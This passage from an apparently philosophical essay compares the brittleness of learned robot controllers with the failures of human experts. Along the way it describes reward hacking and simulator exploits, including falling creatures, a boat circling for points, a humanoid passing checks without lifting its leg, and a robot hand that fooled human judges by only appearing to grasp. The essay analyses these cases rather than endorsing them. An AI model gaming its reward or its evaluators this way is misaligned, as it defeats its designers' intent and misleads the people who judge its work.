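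This reply is right about the size of the errors but goes too far if it implies that their timing was ordinary too. Orientation errors within 3 degrees toppled the robot only when they coincided with badly chosen commands or with forces on its feet, and the adversary arranged the coincidence. In normal use such combinations would arise only by chance, which fits the controller's record of rare failures in the field. But the search had apparently found an extreme form of a more general weakness. When Shi and colleagues disturbed the robot on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, it quickly lost its balance under the original controller but coped better under the one retrained against the adversary.

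The reply does not work for the printed patterns, because a pattern found by search will almost never turn up in a kitchen by accident. Ordinary pictures and packaging will turn up there, but in most of the simulated comparisons a random pattern or an ordinary picture caused a much smaller loss than a pattern found by search.

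## Gaits that exploit the reward

Some controllers do badly even though nobody has moved a camera or pushed the robot, because their training rewarded something other than what the designers wanted. No program can measure "walks well" directly, so designers reward something measurable, such as average forward speed. Training then favors whatever behavior scores highest. Walking may score highest, but other ways of moving forward can also score well, and some are easier to find by trial and error.

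### How a fall can outscore a walk

Suppose a simulator scores each body by the average horizontal speed of its center over a 5-second trial. One body is a rigid pole 10 meters tall that starts about one degree off vertical. It topples about its base and lies flat after a little over 4 seconds. Its center has then moved about 5 meters sideways, so the pole averages about 1 meter per second over the trial without taking a step.

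More generally, a pole of height h that finishes falling within a trial of T seconds has an average speed of about

v = h / (2T)

A clumsy walker that covers half a meter every second scores 0.5 however long the trial lasts. The pole scores higher than the walker in a 5-second trial, the same in a 10-second trial, and only 0.1 in a 50-second trial. Designers who keep trials short to save computing time may therefore make falling the better strategy without noticing.

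Karl Sims had this problem in 1994, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). He evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints, by repeatedly copying the highest scorers with random changes to both body and network. The score was average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. He solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that the energy stored in its height no longer raised its score.

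Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some grew into motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold without jumping. Each was a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

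These creatures did well mainly because of their shape, so they are weak evidence about learned controllers, which usually have to work with a fixed body. Selection of this kind also differs from reinforcement learning, but both keep what scores well. Similar gaits have appeared in both, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues point out in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of 26 such cases from across machine learning. Both collections chose their cases for being surprising, so they can't show how often training goes wrong in this way.

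The cases fall into three groups. In some, the gait depends on an error in the simulator. In others, it obeys the laws of physics but exploits a loophole in the reward. In the rest, the gait is unusual but good.

### Errors in the simulator

Sims also evolved swimmers. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps with Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant until the next step. This introduces small errors that are larger for faster movements. For a body part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, each step multiplies its energy by

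1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is how fast the part swings, in radians per second, and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the part gains 1 percent more energy over 100 steps. If it swings ten times as fast, it gains about 170 percent. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting free energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Other simulators have had similar errors. In work by Nick Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and their undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them out again, and the energy from these pushes made them vibrate across the floor. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let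 them push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground.

Such gaits should fail on a real robot, because real floors and water do not supply the missing energy. This expectation rests on physics rather than on trials with real machines. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber warned of a similar problem in simulators that are themselves neural networks. In 2018 they trained a controller inside a network that had been trained to imitate the video game Doom. The controller moved in ways that stopped the imitation monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. They concluded that a controller could do well in the learned model and fail in the actual environment, usually because it leads to situations unlike those the model was trained on.

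These gaits fit the definition of brittleness because halving the simulator's time step could remove the energy they depend on, even though the task would look the same to an observer.

### Loopholes in the reward

A real 10-meter pole would topple much like the simulated one. Sims's falling creatures and Krcah's somersaulting ones exploited scores that did not measure what their designers meant by walking or jumping. They did not rely on errors in the simulated physics.

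Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, measured several subtler cases in a simulated humanoid 1.91 meters tall, which he trained by reinforcement learning on a laptop. He calls them proxy divergences, meaning that a measure reports success while the thing it stands for is absent. When the humanoid received a command to stand still, it crept forward. Its reward for obeying the command was

r = exp(−v²/σ²)

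where v is its speed and σ was 0.5 meters per second. At 0.2 meters per second it still received 85 percent of the maximum. At very low speeds the loss is about v²/σ², which is only 0.0004 at 1 centimeter per second. Any advantage that grows in direct proportion to speed will outweigh so small a loss, and stepping slightly forward may be easier than balancing on the spot. Bora added a cost proportional to speed, which reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 meters per second.

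In another version, Bora removed the penalty for twisting the waist, and the robot walked with its waist turned to its 45-degree limit at every step. Yet this version did better than the corrected one on the usual statistics, with a reward of 27.4 compared with 25.7, and falls in 2.8 percent of attempts compared with 5.3 percent.

The test for advancing training to a harder task can also have a loophole. Bora wanted the humanoid to stand on one leg while following a reference movement. Training advanced to a larger movement whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The robot passed every check with both feet on the floor. The hip of the leg that should have lifted missed its target by 59 degrees (1.03 radians), but a miss of that size in one joint, lasting about 30 percent of the movement, adds only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10, or about 0.03 radians,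 to the average.

Bora's results come from one simulated robot and one training run, so they show how such failures arise but not how common they are. They are also hard to describe as brittleness, since the humanoid with the twisted waist was, if anything, steadier than the corrected one. By contrast, an earlier version trained with its arms fixed in place fell over when one arm was held out sideways, which is ordinary distribution shift.

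Bora also found that a badly designed test can make weak pushes look more dangerous than strong ones. In his first push test, 88 percent of the robots fell after a sideways push of 0.5 meters per second, but only 50 percent fell after a push of 2 meters per second from the same side. He had started all the robots together, so every push came at the same point in their stride. When he varied the timing and pooled pushes from four directions, 3 percent of walking robots fell after the weaker push and 47 percent after the stronger one.

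The falling pole never had any ability to walk, so a longer trial can't take that ability away. Its score drops by 90 percent when the trial lasts 50 seconds instead of 5, which might be called brittleness, but the drop only shows that the first score was misleading. A creature that exploits a simulator error, by contrast, does swim or crawl in its simulated world, and a small correction to the simulator stops it.

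Controllers can also exploit loopholes on real machines, sometimes with harmful side effects. Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible. But it relied partly on magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to use the method again. The team removed those coils from its control, retrained it and succeeded without the strain.

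### Unorthodox but good solutions

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small, physical two-wheeled robots that had to drive toward a light. The textbook solution connects each light sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers toward the light with slight turns. Many of the evolved robots spun in loops instead, and others drove backward into the light. Spinning looked inefficient, but it was less brittle than the textbook method. It kept working at motor speeds at which the textbook method could not turn quickly enough, tolerated differences between individual robots better, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

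The best-known odd gait is harder to classify. Antoine Cully and colleagues were building a catalog of gaits to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. They described each gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and a program searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of those fractions. They assumed the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The flip did not count against the gait because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second.

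Sumeet Batra and colleagues ran a similar search with a simulated humanoid in 2024. Programs that train humanoids usually end an attempt when the torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring what the robot did well before it. When the researchers removed this rule, the humanoid fell over immediately and pushed itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground.

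Lehman and colleagues list the elbow gait among unexpected but valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit, although the two papers share two authors. Dharna and colleagues also say that the humanoid, like the box surfers, exploited bugs in the physics engine, which would make its gait a simulator error. But they identify no specific bug, and they describe the gait as a result of removing the height rule. If the physics is sound, whether such a gait is a loophole or a good solution depends on what the designers wanted. Cully's team wanted a wide variety of gaits, and a robot with six broken feet might need to walk on its elbows, but sliding on its hips would be a failure for a humanoid meant to walk to the shops.

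Only gaits that rely on simulator errors are clearly brittle. A gait that uses a loophole in the reward may work reliably in many conditions, and a good unorthodox gait may be more robust than the expected one. More training may also increase the use of such loopholes. Bora reports that Alexander Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable systems exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes after an abrupt change in behavior.

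### Whether anything is at stake

These gaits may still be evidence against skillful coping for another reason. In Hubert Dreyfus's account, an expert responds to what the situation calls for. Training by reward instead fits a controller to a number, so it will produce falling if falling raises that number.

At the end of their 1988 article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus give a reason to think this difference matters. They suggest that a network can learn humanlike responses from its own experience, rather than from a trainer who specifies them, only if it shares our sense of which responses are appropriate. For this, they argue, it would have to share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body with similar abilities and a similar "vulnerability to injury". Reinforcement learning meets only part of this description, because the robot learns from its own attempts but its designers supply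 the standard of success.

This would explain why many of the gaits look wrong to us. A person who crossed a room by toppling onto her face or sliding on her hips would get hurt and soon look for another way. Walking all day with her waist twisted to its limit would make her sore. Sims's creatures were not hurt when they hit the ground, and the strain on the reactor did not affect its controller's score. Vulnerability does not explain every case, since creeping forward is painless, but a person asked to stand still would usually understand that she was meant to stay put. Dreyfus and Dreyfus could explain this too, because they think intelligence also requires goals that a person picks up from a culture.

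Designers can try to put vulnerability into the reward by penalizing falls, wasted energy or strain on the joints. Bora's humanoid faced a large penalty for falling, and it kept both feet on the floor, much like a cautious person afraid to fall. But designers have to think of each danger and decide how much it should count. In the reactor, mechanical strain didn't count until the physicists noticed it. A living body can be hurt in many ways that nobody has listed, and people often learn from pain to avoid them.

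But needs and a fragile body are not enough to prevent exploitation, since athletes have both and still look for loopholes in the rules of their sports. These cases show that the particular rewards left out something that a better reward might have included. They do not show that needs and a fragile body are necessary for appropriate behavior. Dreyfus and Dreyfus make the larger claim about purposes and culture conditional on Heidegger and Wittgenstein being right about human beings.

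On the opposing view, these controllers fit their environments very well, but the designers asked for the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets, and it took some skill to time each turn so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

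Bora's one-legged exercise supports this view even more clearly, because keeping its foot down suited the robot's body better than the pose he had asked for. In that pose, the robot's center of mass was 21 centimeters to the side of its supporting foot, so it would have fallen. He tried seven changes to the rewards and other training settings, but none of them got the robot to stand on one leg. He then corrected the reference movement so that the supporting leg leaned by 20 degrees. Even without any learned adjustments, the corrected movement kept the other foot off the ground throughout.

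Even careful designers can misspecify a reward. Dharna and colleagues note that experienced researchers expect most rewards to have loopholes. Loopholes remain when a human judge replaces the formula. In one experiment, people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

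The two views disagree about what it means for a situation to call for an action. For Dreyfus and Dreyfus, this depends on the agent's needs and purposes. If a controller has none, nothing in the lagoon calls for a turn, and the boat's excellent timing serves only a purpose that its designers gave it by mistake. Someone who thinks coping is responding well to one's surroundings can disagree. They can distinguish the boat and the spinning robots from a pole that merely falls, because the boat and the robots keep adjusting to what is around them.

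Brittleness adds little to the case of a critic who thinks skillful coping requires needs and a vulnerable body, because even a robot that walked well on every surface, with its camera moved and people pushing it, would have nothing at stake. Watson and Ficici's spinning robots worked better than the textbook design under several changes, and they had no more at stake than Sims's creatures did.

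## How human experts fail

Testing the argument's third premise requires knowing how human experts fail, which psychologists have studied for decades, mostly in athletes. Experts lose some of their skill when conditions change, and their small errors can grow, as a cloned controller's do. They can fall for opponents' tricks, and they exploit loopholes in rules. They also fail in two ways that have no obvious counterpart in robots.

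### Practice at one distance

A free throw in basketball is an unopposed shot from a line 15 feet from the basket. Players usually take it as a set shot, with their feet on the floor. They seldom take set shots from anywhere else during a game, because a defender could easily block them. An experienced player has therefore practiced the set shot many thousands of times from 15 feet and very little from other distances.

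*Especial Skills* (Keetch, 2009) reports on a series of experiments, which Keetch and her colleagues began publishing in 2005, that measured how far practice spreads. Eight men who played in the top division of American college basketball took 50 set shots from each of seven distances between 9 and 21 feet. Accuracy tends to fall steadily with distance, so the researchers predicted each player's accuracy at 15 feet by fitting a straight line to his results from the other six distances. The average prediction was 72 percent, but the players made 80.8 percent of these shots, about as many as they made from 9 to 11 feet.

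Eight women from a Canadian university team showed the same advantage. They scored 74.9 percent at the free-throw line, against a predicted 68.4, on a scale that gave partial credit for shots that hit the top of the rim. The advantage remained when a tarp hid the markings on the floor. It disappeared when the same women took jump shots, which players practice from all over the court. Nine women who had only played basketball for fun had no advantage at the line, scoring 28.8 percent against a predicted 28.0.

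Researchers disagree about what the extra practice teaches. Keetch found that players also shot better from the free-throw line than from spots off to one side that were also 15 feet from the basket. All of these shots need the same force, so she thinks the advantage depends on the familiar view. In *An especial skill*, Breslin, Hodges and colleagues (2010) found that ten experts had the advantage with a normal ball but not with a heavy one. They concluded that practice had fine-tuned the movement itself. A heavier ball doesn't change the view, so the view can't be the whole explanation.

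The advantage seems to take years to develop. *Especial Skill Effect Across Age and Performance Level* reports that senior players had it but juniors with only three years of practice did not. *Constant or Variable Practice* describes an attempt to create it in beginners through practice at the free-throw line alone. Czyż, Zvonař and Pretorius (2019), in *The Development of Generalized Motor Program in Constant and Variable Practice Conditions*, tried and failed to replicate that work. Their eight beginners took 525 practice shots from the line over five days, then made 27.5 percent of their shots there, compared with a predicted 27.6 percent. The researchers noted that they had counted only hits and misses, which may have been too crude to reveal a small advantage.

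These results show that a modest part of expert skill is specific to the conditions of practice. In Keetch's experiments that part added between 6 and 10 percentage points, and the rest of the skill carried over smoothly to distances from which the players had rarely taken set shots. The players also adjusted quickly. The women shot in groups of six, and at each new distance the first shot was much less accurate than the later ones, with most of the improvement coming by the second shot.

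### Unfamiliar pitches

Some changes impair experts' performance far more. Sports Illustrated's *It's All About Anticipation* (2011) describes a 1964 exhibition at Dodger Stadium in which softball pitcher Eddie Feigner struck out six baseball stars in a row, including Willie Mays and Roberto Clemente. Feigner generally preferred facing great baseball hitters to facing ordinary softball players, because he knew the baseball hitters couldn't hit a softball.

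*Will's World Anticipation* (Carlin, 2011) describes a television show that invited nine of baseball's most feared hitters to face Jennie Finch, the best-known softball pitcher of her day. She threw at a little under 70 miles an hour from 43 feet away. At 68 miles an hour, the ball takes about 0.43 seconds to cover that distance. A 95-mile-an-hour baseball takes about the same time from the usual 60.5 feet, so the hitters did not lack time.

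A likelier explanation is that a hitter has to begin his swing before he has seen much of the ball's flight, so he relies on cues from the pitcher's body. The cues from a softball pitcher's underhand throw are unfamiliar to him. But some of this ability to anticipate does transfer. In one experiment, baseball batters watched videos of cricket bowling and tried to predict the type of delivery from what they saw before the ball was in flight. Only the expert batters could apply their skill to the new sport.

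The softball stories are weak evidence. Feigner joked with the crowd and hid the ball, and the hitters had little reason to prepare for an exhibition. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison or measured how much practice the hitters would have needed to hit his pitches.

### Prism spectacles and stopped escalators

Prism spectacles are a cleaner test because they shift everything a person sees to one side without changing the rest of the task. For a person throwing at a target, this is a little like turning a robot's camera. *In Experts, underlying processes that drive visuomotor adaptation are different* used prisms that turned the view by 16 degrees, which shifted the target's apparent position on the wall by about a meter.

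Martin, Keating and colleagues (1996), in *Throwing while looking through prisms. I. Focal olivocerebellar lesions impair adaptation*, asked people wearing prism spectacles to throw balls of clay at a target. Healthy people at first threw in the direction of their shifted gaze and missed. They adapted as they kept throwing and eventually hit the target, which usually takes a few dozen throws in experiments like this. When the spectacles come off, people miss on the opposite side for a while, so they have changed how they throw, not just worked out where to aim. *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation* also describes fast adaptation, but in those experiments it seemed to stop short of a full correction.

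Martin and colleagues also tested patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, or to the pathway that leads to it from the brainstem. These patients could still throw, but the damage impaired their adaptation to the prisms. So being able to throw does not guarantee being able to recalibrate a throw. Adaptation to prisms may also be limited to the task in which people learned it. In *Inter-task transfer of prism adaptation depends on exposed task mastery*, Fleury, Pastor and colleagues (2020) compared throwing with pointing and found that whether adaptation carried over between them depended on how well people had mastered the first task.

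Walking is a more familiar example, and Rousse and Dreyfus count it as expertise. Many people feel off balance when they step onto a stopped escalator, even though they can see it isn't moving. *Lack of motor prediction, rather than perceptual conflict, evokes an odd sensation* reports that 173 of 194 visitors to a laboratory's open day remembered feeling this.

In an experiment that reproduced the effect, 14 people walked onto a stationary sled at an average of 0.60 meters per second. They then walked onto it 20 times while it moved at 1.2 meters per second, and learned to approach faster, at 0.90. The researchers told them clearly that the sled would not move again. On the next attempt they still approached at 0.71 meters per second, and their upper bodies lurched forward. By the attempt after that, most of the measurements had returned to normal.

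*What the broken escalator phenomenon teaches us about balance*, a review of later experiments, adds that one or two steps onto the moving sled are enough to cause the error, and that people make it even when they try not to. But the error disappears if they walk onto the sled in a different place or with a different gait, so the habit is tied to a narrow set of circumstances.

On real escalators, the escalator's appearance seems to trigger the effect. The researchers who questioned the open-day visitors also built a mock-up of an escalator with covers over its striped treads and handrails. When they removed the covers, 86 percent of participants suddenly began to move differently and feel the odd sensation. Striped metal steps usually mean a moving escalator, so people's bodies respond to them as if the escalator were moving, even when people know the motor is off.

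### Errors that grow

People who get lost without landmarks may walk in circles. In 2009 Jan Souman and his colleagues tested this by asking people to walk in a straight line through a German forest and across part of the Sahara. When the sun was hidden, people in the forest repeatedly walked in circles without noticing. Walkers who could see the sun sometimes veered but did not circle. Blindfolded people often walked in circles less than 20 meters across.

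An older theory attributed veering to a built-in tendency to turn to one side. *Is “Circling” Behavior in Humans Related to Postural Asymmetry?* recounts Schaeffer's 1928 proposal that the same spiraling mechanism was at work in amoebas and humans. Two years later, Lund could not reproduce Schaeffer's results and argued that people veer because their legs are unequal. Neither theory fits Souman's finding that the same person usually veered left on some attempts and right on others. He and his colleagues concluded that small random errors build up in a person's sense of which way is straight ahead.

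A simple model shows how fast such errors can add up. Suppose each step changes a walker's direction by a random angle, typically about 1 degree, and nothing tells her that she has turned. After n steps her direction is typically off by about √n degrees, and her sideways distance from the intended line is about

d ≈ s · σ · √(n³/3)

where s is the length of a step and σ is the typical turn in radians. With steps of 70 centimeters, she is about 7 meters off the line after 100 steps and 20 meters off after 200. This model produces a wandering path rather than a circle. To walk in a circle, she must keep turning the same way for some time, which could happen if her sense of straight ahead itself drifts to one side.

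A glimpse of the sun is enough to keep a walker's errors in direction from building up, because she can compare her direction with something fixed. So people can easily correct this kind of error when they have the information to detect it.

Expert pilots can worsen an error even when they have that information. A pilot who sees the nose of the aircraft rise pushes it down, but if the aircraft responds late, the correction may take effect when the nose is already falling. The pilot then pulls up, again too late, and the swings continue or get larger. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation. It happened to Fred Haise, an experienced test pilot who had flown on Apollo 13, as he landed the prototype Space Shuttle Enterprise in October 1977. The shuttle rocked and bounced on the runway before coming down safely.

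The effect of the delay can be written as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k · xₜ₋₁

where x is the error and k is the strength of the pilot's correction, which is based on the error one moment earlier. Without the delay, a correction with k = 1 would remove the error at once. With the delay, the same correction makes an initial error of 1 run through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on forever. If k is 1.2, the swings grow by about 10 percent at every step, while if k is 0.5 they soon die out. The pilot therefore does better to correct more gently, which is hard to do when the runway is close and the aircraft is swinging.

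### Feints and altered pictures

In 2006 Robin Jackson and his colleagues asked rugby players to judge which way an approaching player would go. Sometimes that player sidestepped, pretending to go one way and then going the other. According to *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition*, skilled players judged these deceptive movements more accurately than novices did but were no better at judging genuine ones.

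Expertise does not fully protect players from feints. *Deceptive Body Movements Reverse Spatial Cueing in Soccer* describes tests of the step-over, in which a player swings a foot over the ball as if to take it in one direction. It often led both more and less skilled observers to predict the wrong direction, though the more skilled ones made fewer mistakes. In a second experiment, observers were told to ignore the player's movements and respond to a target that appeared on one side. The movements still changed how quickly they responded, by about the same amount in both groups. Experience may therefore help players judge a feint without preventing it from automatically drawing their attention.

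Patience is one advantage skilled players have. *Brain regions concerned with the identification of deceptive soccer moves* reports that they often take longer than novices to react when an opponent may be bluffing, and are more accurate as a result.

The pattern can reverse in boxing. The article that summarizes Jackson's study also describes an experiment in which boxers watched videos of an attacker and moved a joystick to avoid a punch or exploit an opening. They were supposed to do nothing when the attacker feinted. Experts responded to 47 percent of the feints, intermediates to 30 percent and beginners to 23 percent. Experts may have learned to react to earlier and subtler signs of a punch, which a good feint copies. This may be a sensible habit in a real fight, since dodging a feint is usually less dangerous than failing to dodge a punch.

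Patterns on the ground can also mislead people, even without an opponent. In *Treacherous Pavements*, Leonards, Fennell and colleagues (2015) asked people to walk straight ahead over common paving patterns. When the pattern ran at an angle, some walkers veered by as much as 8 percent of the distance, or 80 centimeters over 10 meters. The researchers had predicted this because slanted lines bias how people perceive motion.

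The closest human parallel to the printed patterns that disrupt robot arms comes from experiments with pictures altered to fool neural networks. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and his colleagues found that people who saw such pictures for a small fraction of a second made more mistakes about what was in them. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found an effect with longer viewing too. When people chose which of two altered versions of a picture looked more like a cat, they were slightly more likely than chance to pick the one altered to look like a cat to a network.

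Researchers disagree about whether people and networks see the same things in these pictures. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict the labels that networks gave to a wide range of them, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports only weak agreement, which seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as color. When the researchers controlled for these features and other details of the test, agreement dropped to nearly chance.

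Guessing a network's mistake is also different from making it. A person may understand why a network calls a patch of static a robin and still see only static. The studies by Elsayed and by Veerabadran and colleagues are more relevant to human failure because people's own judgments shifted. But the shifts were small, and the experiments did not test whether the images could disrupt a skilled movement.

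### Techniques that exploit the rules

Athletes also find techniques that score well but that nobody had in mind. Before 1968 most high jumpers crossed the bar face down. Dick Fosbury went over backward, headfirst, and won that year's Olympic title with a jump of 2.24 meters. The rules required only that a jumper take off from one foot. The technique works because arching the back lets a jumper clear the bar while the body's center of mass passes close to it or even beneath it. It also depended on the change from sawdust pits to foam, which made landing on one's neck much safer. Within a few years most leading jumpers had adopted the "Fosbury flop."

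Race walkers must not visibly lose contact with the ground, and officials judge this by eye. High-speed film shows that elite walkers often have both feet in the air for a few hundredths of a second at each step, usually too briefly for a judge to see. They train to move as fast as possible without getting caught, so their technique resembles that of the robot hand that learned to look as if it had grasped an object.

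The athletes in both examples control their movements very well, so neither example is a failure of skill. The examples show that human experts, too, adapt their movements to a standard of success someone else wrote, including its gaps.

### Choking under pressure

Some experts fail when the only change in their situation is how much the result matters. This is known as choking, which the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr define as "performing more poorly than expected, given one's level of skill." Many papers on choking use their definition, including *The Movement Kinematics and Learning Strategies Associated with Adopting Different Foci*.

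One explanation is that pressure makes people attend to movements they normally make automatically. According to *Choking under pressure*, when an expert starts controlling a practiced movement step by step, it breaks up and becomes more like a beginner's. A rival explanation, which *Facing the fear* also discusses, is that anxiety draws attention away from the task and toward whatever seems threatening.

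*Performance under pressure in skill tasks* describes a test of the first account that Beilock and Carr published in 2001. In it, 108 students with little or no golf experience practiced putting. The researchers then raised the pressure by offering money, and accuracy generally fell. But students who had practiced under conditions that made them self-conscious putted slightly better under pressure, perhaps because they were used to attending to themselves. In another putting experiment, people under pressure did better when they also had to count down from 100. This is hard to explain if distraction causes choking, but it makes sense if counting kept them from thinking about their stroke.

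The students in the first experiment were practiced beginners, so their results can't show that experts choke more than others. *Under pressure*, a review, claims that they do, citing studies of expert golfers and of soccer players dribbling a ball. If that is right, choking is partly a result of fluency. This fits Hubert Dreyfus's view that an expert does best when absorbed in the situation, but it also means that thinking about one's own wrist can disrupt a skill that took years to learn.

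### Good moves that hide better ones

Familiarity with one solution can make chess players miss a better one. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players positions with two winning solutions, a familiar one and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar solution and missed the shorter one, even though they could find it in similar positions where the familiar one did not work. When the familiar solution was available, they performed about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

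The best players were the least susceptible, so expertise does not simply make people rigid. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) recorded players' eye movements as they looked for the best move. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout the problem, while some experts gradually turned their attention elsewhere and found the better move. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it.

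The chess experts were therefore still checking whether their first idea worked. They were much worse at noticing when another idea worked better, because nothing in the position gave them a reason to keep looking. Chess is also slower and less physical than putting or walking, though Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus often used it as an example of expertise.

### How fast experts recover

The speed of recovery varies widely between these cases. A person who lurches onto a motionless sled walks almost normally on the next attempt, and a basketball player needs about one shot to adjust to a new distance. Someone wearing prism spectacles may need dozens of throws to adjust. A person walking in a forest may keep going in circles as long as clouds hide the sun.

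People seem to recover fastest when they notice the error at once and can correct it by slightly changing a familiar movement. The thrower sees the clay land to one side of the target, but the walker has no sign that she has turned, and the chess player's familiar move still wins. Expert skill is partly specific to the conditions in which people acquired it, and how fast they regain it after those conditions change varies from case to case.

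## Do the failures differ in kind?

The argument's third premise is that robots' failures differ in kind from those of human experts, so we cannot excuse them as we excuse an expert's lapse. Showing that robots fail more often would not establish this. The premise requires a difference like the one between two pupils who each get six of ten multiplication problems wrong. The first can multiply but forgets to carry. The second can't multiply but has memorized the answers to an old test that included four of the problems. Their errors have different causes, and their abilities differ in structure. With more care, the first pupil could solve any new problem of the same type, while the second could solve none.

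The difference must also be relevant to skill. A blind pedestrian and a sighted one use different information to cross a road and probably make different mistakes, but both may be skilled at it. We excuse an expert's lapse mainly because we think something interfered with an ability she has, and we expect her to notice the mistake and recover. These examples suggest five criteria for comparing robots with people: how steeply performance falls as a change in conditions grows, whether the changes that cause failure are relevant to the task, whether both fail in the same cases, whether the performer notices that it is failing, and whether it recovers.

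### Fair comparisons

An unfair comparison can make a machine look less capable than it is. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should separate competence from performance, as psychologists do when they study infants. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they may understand more than their clumsy handling suggests. Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Because chimpanzees might have lacked only the right vocal tract for English, researchers taught one sign language, but he still did not learn its grammar.

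To make a comparison fairer, Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

When a robot fails because its camera was moved, it should be compared with a person under the same limitation. A person who changes seats at a table can still pick up her cup easily because she senses how her eyes and head are turned relative to her body, but a robot with one fixed camera usually gets no information about where that camera is. Moving it is more like displacing a person's eyes, so the right comparison is with someone new to prism spectacles, who also misses at first when reaching for things.

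The comparison is a better defense of the robot's first failures than of its later ones. People wearing prisms soon adapt, but a controller such as π₀ cannot improve from one trial to the next because its network stays fixed. Prisms are also especially disruptive to throwing, since nobody can steer a ball of clay in flight. A person wearing prisms who reaches slowly for a cup can see the gap between her hand and the cup and close it, because the prisms displace both. A robot's camera often shows the hand as well as the cup, so an arm guided by the gap between them could do the same.

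A comparison can also be unfair because it flatters people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas, and researchers overlooked the difference. A critic of robots would make a similar mistake by imagining that human experts never walk in circles or fall for a feint. Buckner also warns that adjectives like "real" and "genuine" let critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

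His defense of neural networks is limited, though, because he leaves open whether their strategies can transfer to radically different tasks. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024), which is about language models, suggests that researchers judge machines harshly out of a reasonable wish not to credit them with humanlike abilities on too little evidence. A bias toward judging them leniently would be no better.

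### How steeply performance falls

Experts and learned controllers can both decline gradually as conditions change. Basketball players lose accuracy fairly smoothly as they move away from the basket, and Cui and colleagues found that some learned controllers also declined gradually when they altered the robots' equipment by increasing amounts. Sudden collapse, which one might expect of robots, also seems to happen to some experts, such as the baseball stars who could not hit a softball.

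Steepness can also be misleading because most tests count only success and failure. Suppose an arm must place its hand within 3 centimeters of the center of a cup, and its aim varies by about 1 centimeter around the average. If moving the camera adds a constant error of b centimeters, the probability of success is

Φ(3 − b) − Φ(−3 − b)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Success is 84 percent when b is 2 centimeters, 50 percent when it is 3 and 16 percent when it is 4. The error has only doubled, but the robot has gone from usually succeeding to usually failing. Measuring the distance by which the hand missed would show a steady decline.

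Whether accuracy drops sharply or gradually also depends on the scale along which researchers change the task. Firestone describes an experiment in which Shimon Ullman and his colleagues asked people and neural networks to recognize objects from small patches of a photograph. People recognized nearly everything until the patch shrank below a critical size, and then almost nothing, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. Ullman's team concluded that people and networks recognize things in fundamentally different ways. But the patches came from experiments on people. When another team used patches selected for a network, the network's accuracy dropped sharply as well.

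Errors that build up over time are not evidence of a difference in kind either. A cloned controller can drift off course faster and faster, but a person walking without landmarks also drifts, and an expert pilot's late corrections can make an aircraft's swings grow. Robots may get worse sooner or after smaller changes, which is a difference of degree.

### Whether the change is relevant to the task

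Lighting should not affect how one picks up a cup, so a robot that fails when a lamp is dimmed seems to be responding to the wrong thing. People sometimes respond to the wrong thing too. The striped metal steps of an escalator make them lurch even when they know it is not moving, and slanted paving can make them veer.

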